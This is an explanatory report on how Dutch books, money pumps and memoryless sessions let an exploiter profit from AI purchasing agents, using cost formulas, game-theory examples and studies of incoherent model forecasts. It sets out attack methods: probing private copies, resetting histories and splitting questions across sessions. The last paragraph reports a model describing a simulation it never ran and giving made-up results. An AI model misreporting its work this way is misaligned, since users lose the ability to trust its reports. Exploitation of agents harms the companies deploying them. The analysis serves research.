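# How resettable copies, cheap queries and memoryless sessions change the exploitation of AI agents

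## Dutch books, money pumps and what exploitation costs

An agent with inconsistent beliefs or preferences can be offered a series of bets or trades that it finds acceptable one by one but that together leave it poorer whatever happens. Philosophers and economists have studied such schemes since the 1920s, mostly to argue about what rationality requires of people. The schemes matter in practice once companies let AI agents (programs built around a language model that can take actions such as placing an order) buy and negotiate for them. AI agents are unusual targets because a stranger can often get access to another instance of the same model and question it in private, an answer can cost less than a cent, and the next conversation may begin with no memory of the last.

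An *exploiter* is someone who profits from a target's inconsistency without knowing more about the world than the target does. A buyer who gets a house cheaply because he alone knows of a planned railway is not an exploiter in this sense, because he has better information and the seller may have reasoned perfectly well. Gustafsson (2022) imposes the same restriction for the same reason in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

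### Two bets that lose together

An agent's *betting quotient* for an event is the price, per unit of payout, at which it will take either side of a bet on that event. An agent with a quotient of 0.6 for a shipment arriving by Friday will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the shipment arrives by then and nothing otherwise, and it will just as readily sell such a ticket for 60 cents. The willingness to take either side matters, as Gillies illustrates in *The subjective theory* with a stock dealer who has to name the value of a share. The dealer quotes low if he knows the customer wants to sell and high if he knows the customer wants to buy. He has to state his real opinion only when he does not know which the customer wants to do.

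Suppose the same agent also has a quotient of 0.6 for the shipment *not* arriving by Friday. The exploiter sells it both tickets for $1.20, and exactly one of them will pay.

| Agent's gain or loss | Shipment arrives | Shipment does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on arrival | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
| Ticket on non-arrival | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Both | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

This is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose it money however events turn out. If the agent had set both quotients at 0.4, the exploiter would have bought the two tickets for 80 cents and collected the dollar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the general result that any betting quotients that break the axioms of probability allow a Dutch book. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse in 1955, showing that if the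 quotients satisfy the axioms, no finite set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss. Probabilities that satisfy the axioms are called *coherent*.

### Three contracts and a dollar a swap

A *money pump* is a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns the agent to its starting position with less money. It is like a Dutch book, but it exploits the agent's preferences rather than its probabilities. Gustafsson traces the first example to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, who credited it to Norman Dalkey. In Gustafsson's version, a dean has three job contracts for a candidate whose preferences among them form a cycle. The candidate pays the dean $20 for each exchange, and after three exchanges has the original contract and $60 less.

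A purchasing agent can end up in the same position by following a rule that seems reasonable. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to choose among three supply contracts. Between any two, the agent prefers the one that is better on at least two of three criteria.

| Contract | Defect rate | Delivery | Warranty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 30 days | 2 years |
| B | 3% | 20 days | 3 years |
| C | 2% | 10 days | 1 year |

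Suppose an agent compares A, B and C on delivery, warranty and defects, and prefers whichever option wins on two of the three. B beats A on delivery and warranty, C beats B on defects and delivery, and A beats C on defects and warranty. The agent therefore prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, even though its rule seems sensible. If it starts with A and pays $1 for each swap, it can trade A for B, B for C and C for A, ending up with the option it started with and $3 less. It can repeat this loss as long as it judges each offer on its own.

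Gustafsson argues that an agent that strictly prefers B to A should be willing to pay some amount, perhaps a very small one, to have B instead. The worst price at which the agent will still accept a deal is its *reservation price*. In the running example, the agent accepts every swap at $1.

### Exploitable, and worth exploiting

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used betting to argue that a person's degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability. Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational preference. These arguments require only that a losing set of trades exist, and an agent that is exploitable in principle may still not be worth the effort of exploiting.

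The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several reasons an incoherent agent's "sure loss" may never become an actual one. The agent may never meet a clever bookmaker, may take steps to avoid one, or may decline to bet. A bookmaker who took the opposite side of every bet would give the agent a sure gain. Constructing the book may also require knowing some very complicated logical truth, so finding the flaw can be hard. Philosophers raise these points to ask whether incoherence is really irrational, but for an exploiter they are obstacles that take resources to overcome.

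The exploiter's accounts fit in one line:

**profit = N·g − (Q·q + A·t + F)**

The formula is simple accounting made for this report, not taken from a source. The figures in the right-hand column below are invented, except for the $3 gain and the token prices used to calculate q.

| Term | Meaning | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| N | Completed exploits | Cycles completed |
| g | Gain from each | $3 |
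| Q | Private queries | 300 |
| q | Price of each query | $0.04 |
| A | Live attempts: offers to the deployed agent, whose acceptance binds its owner | 3 per cycle |
| t | Cost of each live attempt | $0.20 |
| F | Identities and expected penalties | $50 |

Providers charge for text by the token, a word or piece of a word. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give a price of $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million of output for Claude Opus 5.5, a model launched in September. A query with 5,000 tokens of contract documents and a 1,000-token answer therefore costs 4 cents. The $50 could be a 1% chance of a $5,000 penalty. (In reality the chance of getting caught would rise with each cycle, so a flat F flatters the exploiter.)

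With these numbers, an exploiter who completes only one cycle loses money, taking in $3 and spending $62.60. Each further cycle brings in $3 and costs 60 cents in live attempts, so the exploiter breaks even at the 26th cycle. The agent's preferences are equally cyclic throughout, so whether the exploiter recovers the initial expense depends on whether it can complete 26 cycles.

Small flaws make exploitation less profitable. In an example from a supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, betting quotients of 0.51 on a statement and 0.51 on its negation are just as incoherent as 0.6 and 0.6, but yield 2 cents instead of 20. Measured incoherence in language models can be smaller still. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) treated the probabilities that fifteen models gave for share-price movements as betting odds. Against the most coherent model, OpenAI's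 GPT-OSS-120B, a bettor could guarantee an average of about a fifth of a cent per dollar staked. At that rate, it takes roughly $24,000 of bets to earn back a fixed cost of $50. Nobody was offering to take these bets, so the profits in the paper measure inconsistency and are not financial returns.

### How a language-model agent produces an answer

A language model uses a large set of numbers, its *weights*, to compute probabilities for the next token from a text, its *context*. Training fixes the weights. A purchasing agent's context contains the owner's standing instructions (the system prompt), the messages so far, and any documents or search results the software has fetched. The software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Drawing tokens this way is called *sampling*, and the random numbers it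 uses are the agent's *random coins*.

A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance affects the agent's choice. The model assigns each candidate token i a score zᵢ, and the probability of drawing it is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. In a simplified case with two candidates, "accept" and "decline", where "accept" scores one point higher, the agent accepts 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, it almost always accepts. Real agents usually write out some reasoning first, so randomness enters at hundreds of tokens before the one that states the decision.

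Outsiders cannot always adjust the temperature. Andrews and Sarkar wanted a temperature of 1 throughout, but the services they used to access the GPT-5.6 and Claude models did not accept the parameter. Random sampling also does not always produce varied answers. When they asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times at temperature 1, 95% of the answers were identical in all five passes, even though they had asked for probabilities to four decimal places.

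The agent's weights do not change as it works, so it "remembers" only what the software puts back into its context. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's interface as stateless by default, meaning that the customer's program sends the full conversation history with every request. That history may include earlier replies that the model never wrote. An exploiter who controls the history can therefore *reset* the agent, returning it to an earlier state to ask again as if nothing had happened, just by sending a shorter history. An optional feature now keeps the conversation on Anthropic's servers, but a thread expires five minutes after the last request.

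A *session* is one run of an agent, from a fresh start to its end. It is *memoryless* if the agent has no access to anything from earlier runs. A bare model's sessions are memoryless, and an owner who wants the agent to have memory has to build it, for instance by storing notes on past deals and loading them into the context.

### Copying, cheap queries and memorylessness

Being easy to copy and having no memory are separate properties, though people tend to mention them together. An open model that keeps a log of its past deals is easy to copy but has a memory. A private model that starts afresh with every customer has no memory, but an outsider may be unable to copy it.

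Copying reduces A, the number of live attempts. A *copy* is an instance of the same model that the exploiter can question without the deployed agent or its owner learning of it. *Simulation* means running the copy to learn what the agent will do before dealing with it. Without a copy, the exploiter in the example would have to put all 300 exploratory questions to the real purchasing agent, at 20 cents each instead of 4, and the break-even point would rise from 26 cycles to 46. Having 300 unusual offers in the owner's records would probably also raise the expected penalties in F, which would push the break-even point higher still.

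Cheap querying lowers q. A multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer, given as an example in Anthropic's documentation, uses 60 input tokens and 32 output tokens, which cost about $0.0009 at Opus 5.5 prices. A minute of a person's time at $15 an hour costs 25 cents, nearly 300 times as much. Andrews and Sarkar asked their models 365,100 questions, which would cost about $320 at that price per question, though their prompts were longer because each included sixty days of share returns. Few people would answer even a thousandth as many. Prices are also falling: Opus 5.5 costs a fifth less per token than its predecessor, Opus 5.

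Memorylessness raises the possible N. If the purchasing agent meets each offer in a new session, it sees that it holds contract B and is being offered C for a dollar, but not that it held C last week and paid to leave it. A buyer who remembers might stop after two cycles, leaving the exploiter with a loss of $57.20. In this example memory matters far more than the price of queries, because even with free queries the exploiter needs 21 cycles to cover the other costs. A different F would change that, and the owner's ledger may record the swaps even when the agent has no record of them.

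How much of this an exploiter can use depends on their access to the model. With *open weights*, as with GPT-OSS-120B, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines, choose the temperature and the coins, and leave no record with a provider. Through a *public interface*, an exploiter can pay to query the same weights the deployed agent uses, but the provider sees the queries, can ban the customer, may fix the sampling settings, and decides how long the model stays available. Between September 22 and November 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and scheduled the older Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on November 30. An owner who moves to a newer model may remove the flaw, which would limit N whether or not the agent has memory.

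A *private deployment* is harder to probe. Sometimes the model is restricted, as with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to verified organizations. More often, anyone can buy access to the model, but the agent's system prompt, tools, stored notes and contract files are private. The exploiter can then question the bare model and guess at the rest. If the guess is poor, the only way to learn what the agent will accept is to make it an offer, so every question becomes a live attempt at price t.

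## Why agents that decide case by case can be exploited

The purchasing agent pays $3 to get back to contract A because it considers each swap separately. If it considered all three together, it would see that they cost $3 and leave it with the contract it started with. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that Dutch books and money pumps in general work only on agents that decide case by case. Separate sessions of an AI agent decide this way whether or not their owner wants them to.

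### Deciding jointly and deciding separately

Rabinowicz considers an agent that violates some requirement on beliefs or preferences, such as the probability axioms or the ban on cyclic preferences. He assumes that the agent is competent in logic and mathematics and would rather be better off than worse off. An exploiter presents it with a set of offers that together guarantee a loss. If the agent decides on them jointly, it chooses among all the combinations of accepting and refusing. It can work out that refusing everything leaves it better off than accepting everything, whatever happens, so it will not accept the whole set, though it may accept part of it. The exploiter can therefore be sure of a profit only if the agent is *disunified*, meaning that it decides on each offer separately.

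According to Rabinowicz, exploitation arguments show that an agent should have coherent probabilities and preferences if it is going to decide case by case. He does not think they show that incoherence is irrational in itself. He supports this reading with examples and does not claim to have proved it.

Sometimes all the offers come at once, like the two 60-cent tickets on the shipment. An agent that looks at both together sees that it would be paying $1.20 for a certain dollar. The philosopher Brian Skyrms once suggested that an agent that buys both must be confused about logic, because it values the same bets differently depending on how someone presents them. Rabinowicz disagrees, because the value of a package need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. A knife is more useful than a fork, he points out, but a knife and a fork are more useful than two knives. An agent can value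 each ticket at 60 cents and the pair at a dollar without any logical mistake. (A single bet can also guarantee a loss, such as a $1.10 ticket that pays $1 if the shipment either arrives or does not. But only an agent that is bad at logic, or does not mind losing money, would buy it.)

When the offers come one after another, an agent that decides on them jointly has to settle its whole course of action at the start. This is harder than when the offers come together, and the agent may be unable to control what it does later. Rabinowicz concludes that exploitation through a sequence of offers is the more serious threat. To fall for the two shipment tickets, a person would have to ignore one of two offers made at the same time, whereas people often leave decisions about later offers until those offers arrive.

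### Why foresight is not enough

An agent can sometimes protect itself by looking ahead. Suppose the purchasing agent knows that the exploiter will offer three swaps and will leave as soon as the agent refuses one. The agent can reason backwards from the last swap. If it held C, it would pay for that swap and finish with A, $3 poorer. It would rather stop at B having paid $1, so it will refuse the second swap. It accepts the first because it prefers B to A even after paying $1. It ends up with B, and the exploiter gets only $1.

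Rabinowicz's answer is to have the exploiter stay after a refusal and offer the same swap again in the next round. There are still three rounds, but the agent's final position now depends only on how many swaps it has accepted.

| Swaps accepted | Final position |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | B, $1 poorer |
| 2 | C, $2 poorer |
| 3 | A, $3 poorer |

The agent prefers each row to the one above it, although the bottom row is the top row minus $3. In the last round it will accept any swap offered, because that moves it down one row. In the second round it knows it will accept the last swap either way, so accepting now means finishing one row lower than refusing would, and it accepts. The same reasoning applies in the first round, so the agent pays $3 even though it foresaw the outcome.

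The same trick works on beliefs. Rabinowicz uses an example from David Christensen in which an agent suspects that its own future opinion will be too low. Call it a "slump" if the agent's betting quotient for the shipment's arrival falls to 0.5 or less tomorrow. Today the agent gives a slump a probability of 1/5, and thinks that even in a slump the shipment would have a 3/4 chance of arriving. A bookmaker sells it two tickets:

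- a $1 ticket that pays $5 if there is a slump
- a $15 ticket that pays $20 if the shipment arrives, with a refund if there is no slump

Without a slump, the agent loses $1 on the first ticket. With a slump, it gains $4 on that ticket but loses $5 on the other ticket, which the bookmaker then buys back for $10. The agent loses $1 overall in both cases.

An agent that foresees this scheme might refuse today's tickets. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, answered this objection for a closely related scheme by having the bookmaker make tomorrow's offer whether or not the agent buys today. If the bookmaker also adds a few cents to make each of today's tickets slightly better than fair, buying them looks better than refusing.

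A well-known weakness of reasoning backwards is that the agent has to trust that it will choose rationally later, even at points it could reach only by choosing irrationally first. Gustafsson avoids this with a pump that ends as soon as the agent does what backward reasoning recommends. With the supply contracts, the exploiter first asks for $1 to go away and leave the agent with A. If the agent refuses, the exploiter offers a free swap to C, and if it refuses that too, a free swap to B. The agent knows that it would accept B at the last step. It prefers C to B, so it would accept C at the step before. It also prefers keeping A to getting C, even after paying $1, so it pays at once to keep a contract it already had.

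### Levi's objection

The philosopher Isaac Levi, in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books*, argued that such schemes fail to show that cyclic preferences are irrational. When the agent faces the first swap, it can accept or refuse it, but can only predict what it will do about the others. Refusing all three is not one of its options, so it never passes up an available option that is certain to be better. In the passages that Rabinowicz quotes, Levi compares the $3 to a tax on having certain preferences. Changing one's preferences to avoid a tax may be a good idea, but rationality does not require it. Levi's own objection to cyclic preferences is that an agent choosing among A, B and C at once would find something better than each of them. Rabinowicz replies that the agent might still reasonably settle on one, for example by keeping A.

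Rabinowicz asks us to imagine an agent that could settle the whole sequence in advance but never does. Such an agent could refuse every offer, just as someone who buys two bad tickets at once could have refused both. Levi answered that ignoring an available option is irrational in itself, whether or not it leads to a loss. If so, the agent's fault is that it decides separately, and we learn nothing about its preferences from its being exploited. Rabinowicz finds Levi's requirement too demanding, since nobody considers every combination of present and future choices. Gustafsson replies instead that the agent cannot count on itself to refuse later offers, precisely because its preferences are cyclic.

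This dispute is about who is irrational. Everyone agrees that the agent ends up $3 poorer, which is what matters to an exploiter. But Levi's question about which options an agent really has matters for agents that run in sessions.

### Cycles that run across sessions

A company can run a dozen sessions of the purchasing agent at the same time. They share weights and a system prompt, but each has its own context, and none can accept or refuse an offer on behalf of the others. Levi's description fits them exactly, because no session has the option of refusing all three swaps. The company does have that option, since it could collect all the offers and put them to a single session.

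Rabinowicz thought that deciding separately about simultaneous offers was "a purely theoretical construct", because a person would need artificial blinkers to do it. An AI agent's parallel sessions do decide separately, because none of them can see the offers made to the others. His view that sequences of offers are the greater danger may therefore not apply to AI agents.

Parallel sessions can do worse than one agent that meets the same offers in turn. Rabinowicz discusses an example from Adam Elga with two $10 tickets, one paying $25 if a coin lands heads and the other paying $25 if it lands tails. Buying both gives a sure profit of $5. Suppose an agent thinks the probability of heads could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and judges each bet by its worst-case expected value, which is a $5 loss for either ticket alone. If the tickets come in sequence, the agent can foresee that after buying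 one it would buy the other, so it buys both. If two sessions are each offered one ticket at the same time, both refuse and the owner misses the $5.

A money pump can run across sessions in two ways. In one, a single owner's trades are spread over several sessions. On Monday a session swaps contract A for B, on Tuesday another swaps B for C, and on Wednesday a third swaps C for A. The company then has contract A again and $3 less. Each session made only one swap, so none could notice the cycle, and only the company's account shows all three payments.

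The cycle can also close in an instant. If the company has three warehouses, supplied under A, B and C, the exploiter can offer each of them its next contract at the same moment. All three sessions accept. The company still has one of each contract and has paid $3. (This assumes that the warehouses have the same needs. If they differ, the reshuffle might be worth something.)

The other way is to exploit many owners of the same model once each. In the earlier cost example, the exploiter needed 26 cycles to break even. Running all 26 against one company would cost that company $78 and leave 78 swap payments in its records, which somebody would probably notice. Running one cycle against each of 26 companies would cost each of them $3, which hardly anyone would investigate. Memory also helps less, because each company deals with the exploiter for only one cycle, and the exploiter may be gone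 before there is a pattern to recognize.

An exploiter could also sell one swap to each of three companies: A for B to the first, B for C to the second, and C for A to the third. It would collect $3 and end up with the contracts it started with. Each company would have paid $1 for a contract its agent prefers, and none would be back with its original contract. Whether a company lost anything would depend on how well its agent's preferences match its interests.

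### Games with imperfect recall

Game theorists model a forgetful player's decisions as a tree. Each branching point, or node, is where the player or chance acts, and each end point has a payoff. An *information set* is a group of nodes that the player cannot tell apart. A player has *perfect recall* if it always knows which of its information sets it has passed through and what it did there, and *imperfect recall* otherwise. *Absentmindedness* is a form of imperfect recall in which two nodes on the same path belong to the same information set, so the player cannot tell whether it has been in this situation before. The purchasing agent is absentminded if each offer starts a new session, because holding B and being offered C looks the same on the tenth cycle as on the first.

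The standard example is the absentminded driver, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, use a version with three decision points. Imagine three identical junctions on a road. Turning off at the third is worth 6 and every other outcome is worth 0, but the driver cannot remember how many junctions have gone by. A driver who always turns off does so at the first junction and gets 0. One who never turns off also gets 0. If the driver instead goes straight on with probability c at each junction, the expected payoff is

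**6 × c × c × (1 − c)**

The driver's expected payoff is highest at c = 2/3, where it equals 8/9. The driver has to randomize because a fixed rule means doing the same thing at every junction, but getting home requires different actions at different junctions. With perfect recall, a single decision-maker never needs to randomize, and this driver would get the full 6.

A purchasing agent can face the same problem. Suppose ten sessions each receive an offer for the same spare part, and the company needs exactly one. If the sessions all follow the same fixed rule, the company gets ten parts or none. If each session buys with a probability of 1/10, the company gets exactly one part about 39% of the time, much less often than it would with a shared stock list.

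Forgetting does not always lower a player's payoff. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) define the *value of recall* as a player's payoff with perfect recall divided by its payoff without it. For the driver this is 6 divided by 8/9, or 6.75. They prove that it is 1 for a single player that plays optimally, provided there is no absentmindedness and no chance event, because such a player can choose its whole plan in advance and follow it without remembering anything. With absentmindedness the loss can be very large. In one of their examples, a player called Lenny must choose left in the first half of the rounds and right in the second half, but his memory resets every round. His best chance of success is 1 in 16 with four rounds and about 1 in a million with twenty.

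A memoryless purchasing agent can still follow the plan "refuse every paid swap", which lets it keep both contract A and its money. So forgetting alone does not create the money pump, which also depends on the agent's cyclic preferences. The game-theoretic model covers only the forgetting, because it gives every outcome a numerical payoff and so assumes coherent preferences.

Computers have plenty of reliable memory, but Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, give several reasons to apply this model to AI agents. Users may run many instances of the same program, none of which can access what the others know. A distributed system may have to act in one place before learning what happened in another. Designers may make an agent forget to protect privacy, as with a driving assistant that has to judge how good the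 driver is but may not store information about them. And someone may test an agent in simulation before deploying it, so that the deployed agent does not know what the simulated one did. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, stress this last case, because such a test works only if the agent cannot tell whether it is being tested. Vincent Conitzer, a co-author of all four papers, and his colleagues also argue that the model suits AI agents better than people, since it is clear in advance what an AI agent will forget.

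Forgetting can even be an advantage. Berker and colleagues describe an investment bot that offers a free trial. If the bot can remember whether the trial is over, it has an incentive to behave well during the trial and then steal the customer's money, so a sensible customer stays away. If it cannot tell, cheating risks exposure during the trial, so it behaves well throughout and both sides gain.

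### When agents really are memoryless

In the LessWrong post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a reader of Gustafsson's book objected that this assumption is unrealistic. An agent with cyclic preferences could look at the whole tree of offers, pick an outcome that avoids the pump, and stick to that plan. Gustafsson rules this out with Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rational choice at any point depends only on what can still happen from there. The reader took this to mean that the agent has no memory. One commenter agreed that the setting was unrealistic but said that nobody had come up with a richer one that everyone accepts. Another defended it as a toy problem, deliberately simplified to bring out the key issues.

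Gustafsson wrote in a forum discussion of a similar proposal that his argument does not depend on agents having poor memories. An agent may remember that it could have kept A for free, but that chance has gone and gives it no reason to choose differently now. He even relies on memory at one point in his book, where he says that an agent should be able to coordinate its choices over time because it knows what it chose earlier.

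If the purchasing agent starts a new session for every offer, it is memoryless by design and has far fewer ways to avoid exploitation. It cannot follow a plan such as "never pay to return to a contract I gave up", because each session has no record of what earlier sessions gave up. The owner can put "refuse every paid swap" in the system prompt, but then the agent will also refuse swaps that are worth the money.

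The toy problem describes fairly accurately how such an agent loses money. It is weaker evidence that the agent is irrational, because Gustafsson requires the agent to know the whole scheme in advance, and the session that swaps C for A has no information about the two earlier swaps, which the exploiter knows about. It seems more sensible to treat the company as the target, since it bears the loss and has all three payments in its records. If the session were the target, one could say that the exploiter is simply better informed, and so not strictly an exploiter.

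Rabinowicz's conditional advice matters most for agents like this. Suppose the company gives its agent a single scoring rule that ranks C above B and B above A. A session that holds A may pay for B, and a later one may pay for C, but no session will pay to go back to A. The company spends at most $2 and ends up with the contract it ranks highest, even though no session remembers another. The scoring rule does not help with the spare parts, where ten sessions with coherent preferences can still each buy a part when the company needs only one.

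## Finding incoherent probabilities by questioning a copy

An owner's parallel sessions have no access to one another's answers, but an exploiter with a copy of the agent can collect answers from many sessions before making any offers. The exploiter asks the copy a set of logically linked questions, each in a fresh session, and calculates which bets against the answers are certain to win.

### From stated probabilities to a sure profit

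Andrews and Sarkar turned a theorem of de Finetti's into a procedure for language models. The bettor first chooses events with known logical relations, such as a shipment arriving by Friday, arriving at the weekend, and arriving by Sunday. Then it lists the *atoms*, the finest outcomes that these events distinguish. In this example, the atoms are arrival by Friday, arrival at the weekend, and later arrival. In a table M, the entry Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in atom j and 0 if it does not.

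Next, the bettor asks for the probability of each event in a separate session and treats the answer pᵢ as a betting quotient. A stake of bᵢ buys a ticket that pays bᵢ if event i happens, and a negative stake sells one. In atom j, the bettor gains bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) on that ticket. The last step is to find the stakes with the best worst case:

**profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1**

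Stakes are limited because otherwise doubling every bet would double the profit. The solution is the *arbitrage profit*, the largest gain per unit staked that a bettor can guarantee against the stated probabilities, where the amount staked is what the tickets pay out, not what they cost. The problem is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, and an ordinary laptop solves it almost instantly for a dozen or so events.

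Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the method with a particularly incoherent set of answers about a share's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations. The model gave probabilities of 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so its probability should have been the sum of theirs, 0.7833. The bettor buys a $1 ticket on each narrow range and sells one on the wide range.

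| Bettor's gain or loss, in cents | Return from −1 to 0 | Return from 0 to 1 | Any other return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys "−1 to 0" for 40.00 | +60.00 | −40.00 | −40.00 |
| Buys "0 to 1" for 38.33 | −38.33 | +61.67 | −38.33 |
| Sells "−1 to 1" for 81.67 | −18.33 | −18.33 | +81.67 |
| Total | +3.34 | +3.34 | +3.34 |

The bettor gains 3.34 cents on $3 of stakes, which is 0.01113 per unit staked.

Arbitrage profit is also a distance. Suppose some coherent forecast differs from the stated probabilities by at most d on every event. Judged by that forecast, a portfolio with total stakes of 1 has an expected gain of at most d, so it cannot guarantee more than d. The nearest coherent forecast therefore puts a ceiling on the profit, and the minimax theorem guarantees that some portfolio reaches the ceiling:

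**profit = min over π of [ max over i of |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ| ]**

Here π gives each atom a probability, and Mπ is the resulting forecast for the events. In the example, raising both narrow probabilities by 0.01113 and lowering the wide one by the same amount makes the narrow ones add up to the wide one. For the agent with quotients of 0.6 on the shipment arriving and 0.6 on its not arriving, the nearest coherent forecast is 0.5 and 0.5. The arbitrage profit is 0.1, or 10 cents per $1 ticket, which matches the 20 cents the agent lost on two tickets.

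Adding questions to the set can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it, so an exploiter has a reason to keep asking while questions are cheap. Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Anyone who knows a little about markets could take this forecaster's money, but they would be exploiting the forecaster's ignorance rather than an inconsistency.

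### How incoherent current models are

Andrews and Sarkar used 100 stock-days, each pairing a company with a trading day between August and December 2025. Each model saw the previous 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and was asked to forecast the next one. Andrews and Sarkar divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations, and asked about all 14 combinations of ranges that are neither impossible nor certain. They asked each question in its own session, to imitate users who ask separately. Of the 365,100 answers, 345,500 came from GPT-OSS-120B, which they used for most of their variations. The other 14 models each answered every basic question once.

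GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, at least 0.005 on 15 and at least 0.01 on 6. Rounding to four decimal places could account for at most 0.00005 of the profit per unit staked. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average of 0.199, so a bettor could guarantee almost 20 cents per dollar staked on average.

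The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores (the average squared error of their probabilities) ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, although the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. An exploiter that looked only at a model's forecasting record would therefore learn little about how much money it could make from that model.

Questions yield the most profit when some of the answers have to add up to another. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two companies at once and added questions about both returns together, the average profit rose by 0.0024, more than the whole profit in the basic test. Some of that increase was bound to happen, because extra questions cannot lower the profit. They therefore also compared two versions of a set of eight questions, four about single returns and four about pairs. In one version, some of the joint probabilities had to add up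 to one of the single probabilities (all four for pairs of companies, two of the four for pairs of days). The other version had no such sum. The version with the sum produced about 0.001 more profit for pairs of companies and 0.002 more for pairs of days.

Small changes to the questions also mattered. These are the results for GPT-OSS-120B on the 14 basic events:

| Change | Arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
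| Adding how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Naming the company | Slightly higher |
| Naming the company and adding a news headline | Much higher |
| Telling the model to start by counting past returns | Much higher |
| Asking about an event and its complement together | Lower |
| Asking about two loosely related events together | Higher |
| Asking about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
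| Averaging up to five answers to each question | Slightly lower |

Irrelevant remarks could raise the profit tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar added a note from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way". Most of the seven notes they tried made the answers less coherent. In one of the worst, the person admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%. This note may have done badly because it accompanied both the question about an event and the question about its complement, and the two answers cannot both move towards 70% and still add up to 1. An exploiter writes its own messages, so it can try many such remarks on a copy and keep the ones that work.

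Averaging helped little because 95% of the answers were the same in all five passes. An exploiter can therefore ask each question once and expect much the same answer from the same model later. It can also ask about outcomes years away. For returns two, five and ten years ahead, the average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the average for next-day returns.

### Separate sessions and single conversations

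GPT-OSS-120B can produce 14 coherent probabilities, as it did when it was given all 14 questions together. The separate sessions had the same weights and the same data about the share, but none had access to the others' answers. Rabinowicz's point about disunified agents applies here too. An exploiter that wants incoherent answers will therefore ask each question in a separate session.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast with questions about elections, wars and markets. They wrote ten scenarios for each of three rules: an event and its complement must have probabilities that add up to 1, an event cannot be likelier than a broader one that includes it, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. With each question in a separate chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B broke almost every rule in more than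 half of that rule's scenarios. When the questions came in one chat, with the model's earlier answers in context, Gemini broke a rule in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma in one of the 30.

In separate chats, Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. If Gemini traded at those odds, a bettor could buy a ticket from it for 60 cents that pays $1 if the first prediction comes true, and sell it a similar ticket on the second for 80 cents. The bettor would keep the 20-cent difference whatever happened, and gain another dollar if Russia controlled at least 70% but less than 75%.

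Filbry and colleagues counted violations of any size, so their percentages are a poor guide to how much money a bettor could make. Their rules also cover only one or two events at a time, so they would miss the share-return example, in which no two of the three answers conflict. Some of their pairs may not be equivalent. Qwen gave a 70% chance that courts would block certain restrictions on mail-in ballots and a 60% chance that they would strike them down. But a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so the two answers may be coherent. A bettor who bought the cheaper ticket and sold the more expensive one would lose 90 cents if that happened. The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the bettor's table of which events imply which.

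An earlier study, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) by Daniel Paleka and colleagues, also measured inconsistency by the profit an arbitrageur could make. It checked selected logical relations separately, whereas Andrews and Sarkar's program uses all the relations in a set at once. On questions drawn from the news, GPT-4o mini scored an average of 0.036 on pairs of an event and its negation, with violations in 43% of cases, and 0.013 on paraphrases, with violations in 27%. These scores are not directly comparable with Andrews and Sarkar's because the questions and the sets of events were different. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusts the model's answers to make them consistent, and four rounds of adjustment lowered the negation score to 0.004.

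Probabilities should also stay consistent as new evidence arrives. Filbry and colleagues gave Gemma an invented problem about identifying a protein and all the probabilities needed to solve it. After one measurement, the correct answer was 96.7% for one protein and 3.3% for another. Gemma answered 64.3% and 35.7% when it had to reply immediately, and got the exact figures when it could reason first. On a harder problem with no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed to run code to get close. When it couldn't run code, it described a simulation it had never run and reported made-up results.

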